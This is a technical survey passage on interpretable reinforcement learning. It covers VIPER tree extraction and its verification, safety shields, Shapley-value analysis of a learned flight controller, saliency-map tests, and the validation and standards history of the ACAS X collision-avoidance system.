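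A good decision tree is hard to train by trial and error, because the usual algorithms improve a policy through many tiny adjustments, while the answer to a tree's yes-or-no question changes abruptly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore trains a neural network first and fits a tree to it. The paper uses trees mainly because existing software can quickly prove properties of them, although its algorithm, VIPER, is best known as a method of explanation.

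### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER starts from a trained network and its Q-values, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network is in control.
2. Label every recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
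4. Fit a new tree to that sample with CART, a standard algorithm that keeps adding the question that best separates the actions.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each. After the last round, VIPER tests the trees from all the rounds and keeps the best one.

The weight of a state in step 3 is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the network's policy and $V$ is the value of following it from $s$. The weight is what the worst possible action would cost. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same number that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose its clips. For the delivery drone halfway along its route it is 70, so that state would appear 35 times as often in the sample as one with a weight of 2. VIPER also shares the weakness of HIGHLIGHTS, so the tree may learn badly how to handle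 any danger that the network underestimates.

### Why plain imitation does worse

The simplest way to copy a network is to record its runs and fit a tree to them. But a good network rarely reaches bad states, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. One small mistake can take the tree into a state missing from the recordings and lead to more mistakes. Running the tree in step 1 adds the missing examples, an idea from an earlier algorithm called DAgger. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that DAgger produced better policies than plain copying on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

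DAgger still treats every wrong action as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this problem with a corridor where the largest reward lies down a side turning near the left end and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. An algorithm that only counts disagreements with the network would choose a policy that always goes left, which differs from the network only at the turning but earns nothing. It would reject a policy that always goes right because that policy disagrees with the network almost everywhere, even though it earns nearly the maximum reward.

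They also prove a bound for a general version of their algorithm. If $J$ is the negative of the total reward, $T$ the number of steps and $\varepsilon_N$ the weighted error in training, then with enough rounds one of the policies $\hat{\pi}$ very probably satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

The last term stays small as $T$ grows. DAgger's bound multiplies $T\varepsilon_N$ by the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause, which may grow with $T$. The proof does not strictly cover trees, because CART lacks a mathematical property that the proof requires. Still, the weighting made a large difference in practice. DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to win every point in Pong, while VIPER needed one of 769.

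### What Bastani and colleagues proved

| Task | Nodes | Reward, tree | Reward, network | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the inputs can change in five states without changing the action |
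| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

For toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues wrote the rules of the game and the tree as one logical formula and used a program, Z3, to search for a game that the tree would lose. The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but Z3 found a losing game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. They repaired the tree by adding a question at the top that leads to a safer action in that situation. Z3 then found no losing game, which proves that none exists for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and has at least a minimum vertical speed. Each search took about five seconds.

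Checking a decision tree's behavior is much faster than checking a neural network's. In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took less than three seconds per state. For a network, Reluplex, a program for proving properties of neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

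The cart-pole proofs depend on approximations of the physics. The tree and the network both earned perfect scores, but neither was stable in the control engineer's sense of settling back to upright after a small disturbance. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a classical controller instead of the network.

### Which controller the proof covers

A certifier has to ask which of the two controllers will be in the product, because the proof applies only to the repaired tree, and only as far as the model of the environment is right. If the engineers install the network and keep the tree as a description of it, the controller in the product has not been verified. In toy Pong, the original network did not miss the ball that the tree missed, but Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether the network has other faults.

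Suppose a drone makes 10,000 decisions in testing, 100 of them with a power line less than 30 metres ahead.

| | Power line ahead (100 decisions) | No power line (9,900 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Turns away every time | Flies on |
| Network | Flies on every time | Flies on |

The tree agrees with the network 99 per cent of the time, but they could still differ whenever the drone approaches a power line. A program could prove that the tree never flies on towards the line, even if the network always does. If instead the tree flew on and the network turned away, the agreement would still be 99 per cent, and installing the tree would make a safe drone dangerous. The attempted proof would then fail, and the engineers would find the fault before the tree flew the drone.

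A proof about the tree can carry over if the engineers can bound the gap. Under identical conditions, the two controllers fly identically until they first disagree. If the tree never crashes, and the tree would choose differently in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the network's decisions, then over a flight of $T$ decisions

$$P(\text{network crashes}) \le T\varepsilon$$

With 200 decisions per flight and 99 per cent agreement, the bound is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Showing that the network crashes on at most one flight in 10,000 would require $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.0000005. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the engineers would need about six million independent test decisions, drawn from conditions like those of real flights, with no disagreements. They could instead prove that the network and the tree agree in every state near a power line, but this requires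 verifying the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. For controllers with continuous commands, it is enough to prove that the network's commands never differ from the tree's by more than the safety proof can tolerate.

Agreement with the network does not reliably predict even ordinary performance. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted several simple models to a network that plays Lunar Lander. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0 per cent of states and earned 45.6 per cent of the network's reward. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a probability for each action, agreed in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of the network's reward.

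### Training the tree itself

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) removes the gap between a neural network and the tree that replaces it by training the tree directly. The tree chooses actions through ordinary yes-or-no questions, but the training method, SYMPOL, ignores the abrupt step between yes and no when it calculates how to improve the tree. A neural network still estimates future reward during training, but the trained tree chooses actions without it.

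One of Marton and colleagues' trees shows how an engineer can find a flaw by reading a policy. The agent had to cross a small grid world to a goal in the top right corner without stepping into lava, and it succeeded every time. But its tree contained only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and nothing about the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. This is the same kind of failure as the CoinRun agent's, but here the engineers could see it in the policy before they built a test for it. When they retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random places, it learned to look for the goal.

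### Shields and how to explain them

Engineers can also keep the network and limit its actions with a shield, a program that checks the available actions at every step and blocks the ones that are too risky. The network chooses among the rest. The safety argument then depends on the shield and its model of the world, regardless of what the network has learned.

The shield in Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, needs an MDP of the environment and a formal safety rule, such as "never come within 20 metres of another car". It calculates the risk of each action over the next $h$ steps:

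$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{\pi} \Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{violation within } h-1 \text{ steps from } s')$$

The risk of an action $a$ is the chance of breaking the rule if the agent takes $a$ now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. The designers set a threshold for this risk. A state is safe if every action's risk is below the threshold, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none are. A state that already breaks the rule is unsafe. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action.

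The finished shield is a table of allowed actions for every state, with thousands of rows, too many for a person to read. Rieder and colleagues explain it in three stages. Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and the operator wants to know why it isn't allowed to keep its speed. A first tree sorts states into the four categories and shows that this state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree, covering only critical states, shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is under 5 metres. The third stage shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle after one step, and even braking would then not prevent a collision.

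Rieder and colleagues require the first tree to classify every state correctly, so its categories match the shield's exactly. They tested the method on a frozen lake with holes, a motorway and an aircraft that must stay near the centreline of a taxiway.

| Setting | Table entries | Nodes, one tree for everything | Nodes, first tree | Nodes, second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
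| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting the explanation helped most in the largest setting, where an operator would have to read about 100 nodes instead of 555. With three lanes and fixed speeds, a single tree was already small. On the frozen lake, the trees were larger when holes covered a fifth of the grid, because neighbouring holes made dangerous states harder to tell from critical ones.

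The trees are compact partly because the designers supplied useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole or the distance left if the car brakes now. In the three-lane setting, Rieder and colleagues say that adding one more such quantity would shrink the first tree drastically but would require more detailed knowledge of the problem. They measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to later work.

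These explanations cover what the agent may not do and why, but not why it overtakes when it could also have stayed in its lane. Like the explanation of the taxi's detour, they are only as reliable as the model of the environment. An error in that model can also make the shield allow a dangerous action.

### One tree for actions, values and dynamics

Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TripleTree*, wanted a tree that describes more than the policy. Their program needs no access to the network. It records the agent's states, actions and rewards, then groups the states so that three things are similar within each group: the action, the reward that followed in the long run, and the change in the state over the next step. It scores every possible question by

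$$G = \theta_A \frac{G_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{G_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{G_D}{I_D}$$

$G_A$, $G_V$ and $G_D$ measure how much the question reduces the variation in actions, values and state changes, respectively. Dividing by $I$, the variation in the full data, puts them on the same scale. The user chooses the weights $\theta$. With all the weight on actions, the result is an ordinary policy tree. Each leaf also stores the probabilities of moving to other leaves, so the program can sketch typical routes.

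On a simple road with walls at both ends, a tree that gave equal weight to actions, movements and values predicted actions and movements almost as well as trees devoted to just one of the three, but lost more accuracy on values. In Lunar Lander, Bewley and Lawry grew a tree with 450 leaves from 100,000 observations of a high-scoring agent and turned it into charts. These showed faults that were not apparent from the agent's score. Although the task is symmetrical, the agent flew in a wider curve when it approached from the right, and sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. It also tended to overshoot when straightening up from a tilt to the right.

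The three kinds of prediction correspond roughly to policy, task and environment, but they do not always distinguish the causes of a surprise. When the delivery drone turns back in the battery history, its recorded value would be −240, which points to the reward. In both the windy and the faulty history, the value would be −10, with the same action and the same movement towards home. The tree could not distinguish these two histories, because the drone never flew on to record the weather ahead.

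### Whether readable policies perform worse

Vouros warned against assuming that readable policies perform worse, and newer experiments provide some evidence both for and against that assumption. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted networks for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows some of their results alongside one from Marton and colleagues, whose trees had at most 128 leaves.

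| Task | Source | Reward, tree | Reward, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Marton and colleagues | −57 | 241 |
| Lunar Lander | Ringer and Tokic | 233 | 149 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | Ringer and Tokic | 355 | 355 |
| Walker (simulated robot) | Ringer and Tokic | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | 5,023 | 8,898 |

The Lunar Lander results conflict, partly because the trees differ in size and partly because the networks differ. The task is usually considered solved at 200 points, and the network that Ringer and Tokic's tree beat had not reached that score. They suspect that the network had learned accidental details of its training and that the simpler tree smoothed them out. For the walker and the half-cheetah, they think the limit on leaves was probably too low.

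Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with about 40,000 policies copied from neural networks. They conclude that a more readable policy does not necessarily get less reward, and sometimes gets more. No type of policy was best in every environment. A tree gave the best balance of readability and reward in Pong, while a small neural network did in Lunar Lander. None of their policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state consists of 180 numbers.

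How well a tree can replace a network therefore depends on the task. Marton and colleagues found that trees did well in grid worlds, where questions such as "Is there lava ahead?" have natural yes-or-no answers. In one grid world, the tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760. They consider trees less suited to physical relationships, which matters for flight controllers. A tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate a smooth relationship between speed and pitch in steps, and finer steps need more leaves.

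### How large a tree can people read?

Performance and readability are hard to compare fairly when the trees that perform well are very large. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following one decision and reading the whole policy. VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong had a depth of at most 16, so a reader can trace any single decision by answering at most 16 questions, but reading the whole tree means following the paths to 385 leaves. Trees scored as more readable than neural networks when Kohler and colleagues used computing time as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, but some networks scored better when they used the size of the written-out program.

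Researchers who insist on the second kind of reading set a low limit on tree size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that VIPER's trees give a rule for every action, but denies that people can work through the deep ones themselves. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a 29-node tree for swinging up and balancing a pole may be too large to interpret exactly, although an engineer can still understand its parts and verify its properties. In a user study for *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), people worked with trees that had two and three leaves.

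A tree's size is only a rough measure of how readable it is, because its questions also have to mean something to the reader. One of the trees by Qian and colleagues reaches a decision in Ms. Pac-Man after three questions: whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, whether feature 7 is at most 1.97 and whether feature 11 is at most 20.08. These features are unnamed values that a network computed from the screen, so a person could follow the tree perfectly without learning anything about the ghosts. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out a tree's actions, but this tests only whether people can follow the tree, since the correct answer is whatever the tree does. Ringer and Tokic also point out that people may find a larger tree with clear questions easier to read than a smaller one without them.

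Ringer and Tokic tried to shrink their trees after training. Their program removes the nodes that the policy visits least often, runs the smaller tree, and keeps the change only if the reward stays above a set minimum. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the average reward fell from 237 points with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. The scores varied so much between landings that the rise may be due to chance, but a patient reader could follow a tree with 32 leaves.

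This way of pruning is risky for a safety-critical controller. If none of the test flights goes near a power line, removing the branch that steers the drone away from power lines doesn't reduce the reward, so the program can remove it.

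## Policy: which inputs drive a learned flight controller

When a decision tree would be too coarse to replace a flight controller, engineers can keep the network and use feature attribution, which measures how much each input contributes to the network's commands. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) of Delft University of Technology applied this method to a controller that flew a simulated business jet close to a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To their surprise, the controller's commands seemed to depend on its inputs in an almost straight-line way, with slopes that kept changing.

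### A controller that keeps learning in flight

The aircraft was a Cessna Citation, as in the study of reward decomposition, but this model was non-linear and covered motion in every direction. Conventional controllers set targets for how fast the aircraft should pitch and roll. Two learned controllers, one for the elevator and one for the ailerons and rudder, moved these surfaces 50 times a second to meet the targets.

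Each learned controller has an actor that chooses the commands, a critic that estimates how the value of the situation changes with each measurement, and a simple model of how the aircraft responds to small control movements. All three keep learning during the flight. The actor is a small network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. Each neuron applies the tanh function, which is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The reward depends only on how far the aircraft is from its targets. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of adaptive controllers of this general kind in real flight rather than simulation.

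De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen chose three manoeuvres to push the aircraft out of its ordinary, nearly linear range. In the first two, the target pitch rate swung between 5 degrees per second up and 5 down. It did so every 5 seconds in one, flown at 58 metres per second, and every 20 seconds in the other, flown at 56, close to the stall speed of about 55. In the third, the aircraft had to follow a changing roll rate while flying with its nose 13 degrees to one side of its direction of travel. Training took 500 to 1,000 seconds of simulated flight, compared with about 60 in ordinary conditions, and roughly half of the attempts at the slower pitch manoeuvre failed.

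### Linear control laws and gain scheduling

A linear control law multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, called a gain, and adds up the results. For the elevator angle $\delta_e$, it would be

$$\delta_e = \delta_{\text{trim}} + c_q q + c_\alpha \alpha + c_\theta \theta + c_R q_R$$

where $\delta_{\text{trim}}$ is the setting for steady flight, $q$ the pitch rate, $\alpha$ the angle at which the wing meets the air, $\theta$ the pitch angle and $q_R$ the target pitch rate. The four $c$'s are the gains.

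An aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, so one set of controller gains is rarely enough. In gain scheduling, engineers calculate a set for each of many flight conditions, and the flight computer switches between them. According to de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, certified aircraft currently use such families of linear controllers.

Linear laws are attractive because engineers can calculate whether they are stable. Suppose a small disturbance grows by 2 per cent at every step if nobody corrects it, and a gain of $k$ removes a fraction $0.1k$ of it, so that each step multiplies the disturbance by $1.02 - 0.1k$. With $k = 0.5$ the factor is 0.97 and the disturbance dies away, but with $k = 0.1$ the factor is 1.01 and it grows. Engineers can also calculate how wrong their model of the aircraft may be before the law fails. If a neural network behaves like a linear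 law, they can begin to apply these methods to it. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) also counts a match between a learned policy and the logic of a known controller as evidence that the policy has a physical basis.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

The Delft study used Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are the network's inputs and the winnings are its output. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

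$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $C$ is any group of them without $i$, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the inputs in $C$ are known. The value of input $i$ is the change in output when $i$ is revealed, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time. The values of all the inputs add up to the actual output minus the baseline, which is the output with no inputs known.

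*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, the direction and distance to a destination. A self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign shows both, and it turns right. If it could not read the sign at all, it would turn right half the time.

Suppose the car uses only the direction. Revealing the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, whether or not the distance has been revealed, so the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. Suppose a second car would turn right after reading either item. Whichever item comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25. Both cars turn right when they can read the whole sign, and their attributions differ only because of what they would do if part of it were missing.

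A flight controller normally has all its measurements, so engineers need a stand-in for the missing ones. SHAP, the most widely used family of programs for this, typically takes values from a background sample of recorded states. If the law is linear and the program treats the inputs as independent, the result is simple:

$$\phi_i = c_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current measurement and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average in the background sample. A plot of attribution against measurement is then a straight line whose slope is the gain.

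### What the plots showed

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen used DeepSHAP, a fast way to approximate SHAP values for neural networks. DeepSHAP assumes fixed weights, but this controller never stops adjusting them. They therefore picked a stretch of each flight in which every weight varied by less than 10 per cent of the largest weight, a limit they call "rather arbitrary". They froze the network as it was halfway through that stretch and used 200 random states from the same stretch.

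The plots were almost perfectly straight, and most of the slopes made sense to a control engineer. For example, the faster the nose was rising, the more the controller used the elevator to push it down, which damps the motion. One odd slope showed that the higher the nose already was, the more the controller pushed it up. The paper suggests that the controller was compensating for a time lag or for the aircraft's natural damping, but it tests neither explanation.

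The straight lines were tested by building a linear law from their slopes, feeding it the recorded measurements and comparing its commands with the real ones. The match was close for the ailerons and rudder but poor for the elevator. In the slower pitch manoeuvre, the linear law did not reproduce a second, faster oscillation in the elevator's movement.

They then cut the stretch from the faster manoeuvre into ten pieces and one 20-second cycle of the slower one into six, and repeated the analysis for each piece, which improved the match. The slopes changed from piece to piece, especially for the pitch angle, and the plots curved slightly when the aircraft was recovering from a stall. They concluded that the controller copes with a non-linear aircraft mainly by adjusting a linear law as it flies, like an extreme form of gain scheduling.

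### How well the conclusion holds up

The straight plots are good evidence that the frozen network is close to linear in the sampled states. Shapley values add up to the output, so if every plot were exactly straight, the output would be a weighted sum of the measurements in those states. The improved match after dividing the flight into segments is weaker evidence, because any smooth curve looks straight in short enough pieces.

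A slight bend can also matter more than it seems. In the faster pitch manoeuvre, the pitch rate accounts for up to tens of degrees of elevator movement and the angle of attack for only about one degree. A 5 per cent error in a contribution of 20 degrees is one degree, about as much as the angle of attack contributes in total.

The network's design may explain some of the linearity. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen left out the constant offsets, called biases, that neurons usually have. Without them, reversing the sign of every input reverses the output, so the network cannot represent a response to the square of a measurement, for example, although they argue that it could in theory have learned a function of any shape. In De Haro Pizarroso's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, a controller trained with another algorithm, Soft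 Actor-Critic, had non-linear laws. The finding therefore does not extend from this one design to learned flight controllers in general.

The Delft controller differs from ordinary gain scheduling in a way that would matter to a certifier. Engineers fix an ordinary schedule before the flight and can examine every entry, but the Delft controller's gains depend on what it has learned so far, so it could fly through the same speed and angle twice with different gains. Changing quickly between sets of gains can make an aircraft unstable, even if each set is stable by itself. In the last 25 seconds of the faster pitch manoeuvre, learning broke down and the elevator began to chatter. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen left those seconds out of the analysis, which is reasonable for studying a working controller, but a safety assessment would examine those seconds first.

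### Baselines and correlated inputs

In the sideways manoeuvre, the target for the sideslip angle stayed at 13 degrees throughout. It therefore always equalled its average, which made its attribution, $c_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, zero however large the gain. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen infer from this that the controller had learned to do without the target, but the attribution would be zero whether or not the controller used it. To find out, they would have to change the target.

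Qian and colleagues found a similar effect in Ms. Pac-Man. One of their agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, so its attributions were negligible for every feature. An important sensor could likewise look irrelevant if the attributions come from an uneventful flight.

Measurements that move together are harder to deal with. Suppose the elevator command is $2q - 3q_R$, where $q$ is the measured rate and $q_R$ is the target rate. Both rates average zero, and the aircraft follows its target so well that they are always equal. When both are 5 degrees per second, the command is −5 degrees.

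| Assumption about a missing input | Pitch rate | Target pitch rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the known input | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Inferred from the known input | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |

Under the second assumption, either rate alone reveals the other and hence the whole command, so the two rates share the credit equally. The pitch rate's contribution changes sign, and an engineer who mistook it for a gain would think the controller amplifies the motion instead of damping it. Beechey and colleagues explain that contributions under the first assumption show which inputs the formula uses, whereas those under the second show which information it depends on. The first is better for recovering gains, but it gives the network combinations of inputs that may never occur in flight, such as the nose pitching up fast while the target is to pitch down.

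The choice of method also affects explanations of real machines. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared two methods on a robot arm that had learned to move a lever. When the arm pushed the lever, the method that treats inputs as independent gave more credit to the arm's distance from the lever. The method that accounts for cause and effect gave more to the angles of the arm's joints, which determine that distance. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal method because it agrees better with intuition, but an explanation can do that and still misdescribe the network. Their software also forced them to specify some causal links that they knew might not exist.

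### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

Researchers often use attributions to explain why an agent behaves as it does. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that 11 papers used saliency maps to support 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of two Atari games that let them move objects and change the rules of the display. They trained one type of agent and tried three kinds of saliency map.

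The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A saliency map lit up around a gap in the wall, which seemed to confirm a popular idea that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. If they do, the map should light up around the tunnel wherever it is. But when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the bright area grew weaker with the tunnel toward the left and stronger with it toward the right. The agent may never have seen some of these walls, but a general skill of aiming at tunnels should have worked on them too.

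The other two claims were about Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The first was that the agent used the displayed score as a guide, since the score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the agent's results to different degrees, but the saliency maps stayed much the same, so they gave little indication of how the agent used the score. The second claim was that enemies became more salient as they came closer. In recorded play, the correlations between distance and salience were weak and inconsistent, and when the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on salience.

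Results from two games and one type of agent show that a convincing interpretation of a saliency map can fail a simple test, but they are too narrow to show that the maps are always misleading. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described them as mainly an exploratory tool in this field.

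The Delft controller's inputs are named measurements, so nobody has to guess which object a group of pixels represents. But the explanations for its odd response to pitch angle are still conjecture. To test the one based on natural damping, engineers could change the damping in the simulator, retrain the controller and check whether the slope changes as predicted.

### How accurate are the attributions themselves?

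Calculating exact Shapley values for $n$ inputs requires the output for all $2^n$ possible groups of inputs, so most programs approximate them. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to predict the values and measured the errors in a code-breaking game with 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answers. The average squared error fell below 0.01. In versions with billions of states, they could no longer check the accuracy. The training error was still small, but it only showed that one network had learned to match another network's approximation.

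Beechey and Şimşek also tried to explain an agent while it was still learning. When they updated the explanation once or twice for every change to the agent, the explanation's error jumped whenever the agent improved quickly. With ten or more updates per change, the error stayed fairly low. The same difficulty made a single frozen snapshot a poor guide to the Delft elevator controller. They add that continuous measurements, such as an aircraft's, remain a challenge because the recorded states cover so few of the possible ones.

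### Checks that would make the evidence stronger

The elevator network has four inputs, which form only 16 possible subsets. With 200 background states, computing exact Shapley values for one moment would take 3,200 runs of a ten-neuron network, which is trivial for a computer. Engineers could use these exact values to rule out errors from DeepSHAP's approximation.

Engineers could run a more direct check without attributions by freezing the network, fitting a linear law to its commands, and reporting the largest error on states left out of the fit. The Delft comparison mixed two sources of error because it tested a law from a frozen network against commands from a network that kept changing. Testing the frozen network separately would show how much of the mismatch came from curvature and how much from continued learning.

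For a network this small, engineers can even bound the error for states that nobody has sampled. If $L$ is the elevator's limit, $z_j$ the weighted sum of measurements entering neuron $j$ and $w_j$ the weight on its output, the command relative to trim is

$$\delta = L \tanh(u), \qquad u = \sum_j w_j \tanh(z_j)$$

Since $\tanh(z)$ differs from $z$ by at most $|z|^3/3$, the error of the linear law $L\sum_j w_j z_j$ satisfies

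$$\Big|\delta - L\sum_j w_j z_j\Big| \le \frac{L}{3}\Big(|u|^3 + \sum_j |w_j|\,|z_j|^3\Big)$$

The bound is tight for small commands and loose for large ones. With a limit of 20.05 degrees, the output function alone reduces a linear command of 5 degrees to 4.9 degrees, and a command of 15 degrees to 12.7. The linear description is therefore least accurate when the controller must give large commands, as in a stall.

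A small error in the command still does not prove that the aircraft is stable, because each command changes the next set of measurements. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* warns that tests that mask sensors also have to allow for this feedback. Engineers would need to fly the linear law in the simulator, with gusts and sensor errors, and calculate whether its stability margins can tolerate the largest difference between its commands and the network's. They should also repeat the analysis over many training runs, including the failed ones.

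These calculations apply to only one set of weights. Engineers could freeze the weights before flight to keep the results valid, but the controller would then lose its ability to adapt to damage or unexpected conditions, which is the main reason for using this kind of controller.

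## ACAS X: a computed collision-avoidance policy and how it was validated

Aviation standards bodies have accepted one policy computed from a Markov decision process. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. Its designers wrote down the states, actions, probabilities and costs, and a computer calculated the best action for every state rather than learning it by trial and error.

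This method, called dynamic programming, finds the best policy for the model it is given, apart from errors caused by rounding the states to a grid. It cannot pick up an accidental link like the one between water and low value, which nearly rules out one of the three reasons the delivery drone might have turned back. When early versions of ACAS X gave strange advice, the designers could look for the cause in the model or the costs, and they found faults in both.

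### What the standards bodies have accepted

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners have to carry. TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies many hand-written rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one revision with only a few changes to these rules took nearly six years.

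*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, a US organisation that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018. On 2 October, RTCA published the 1,366-page *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018), known as DO-385. Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance* gives the dates of the European equivalent. The unmanned variant has its own standard, DO-386. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) describes it, and ARINC's *Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) lists DO-386 among its requirements.

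| Variant | Intended use | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Xa and Xo | Large aircraft; Xo adds procedures such as approaches to parallel runways | DO-385, October 2018; European ED-256, October 2018, revised June 2023 |
| Xu | Unmanned aircraft | DO-386, out by January 2021 |
| sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | DO-396, December 2022 |
| Xr | Helicopters | In development in September 2023 |

Manufacturers build equipment to a standard, but each unit and its installation still need an aviation authority's approval. The US order for Xa equipment took effect on 28 February 2020. Maggard (2023) reported for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that, as of September 2023, nobody had received or applied for certification under it. US operating rules allowed Xa by then, but European rules did not. The evidence behind the standard therefore comes from development and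 testing, not from years of airline service.

### Environment: two models of the sky

The designers used one model of the environment to calculate the policy and others to test it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. For vertical advice, a state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. Representing all horizontal movement by $\tau$ keeps the number of states manageable. The other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates at random, and the pilot responds to an advisory after a random delay. For example, if the chance of responding were one in five each second, the average delay would be five seconds, but about a third of pilots would take longer.

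The pilot model matters because people do not always follow advice. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS instructed one crew to climb, but the pilot descended, as the air traffic controller had ordered. The other crew also descended, following TCAS. The TCAS rules did not allow the reversal that would have prevented the collision.

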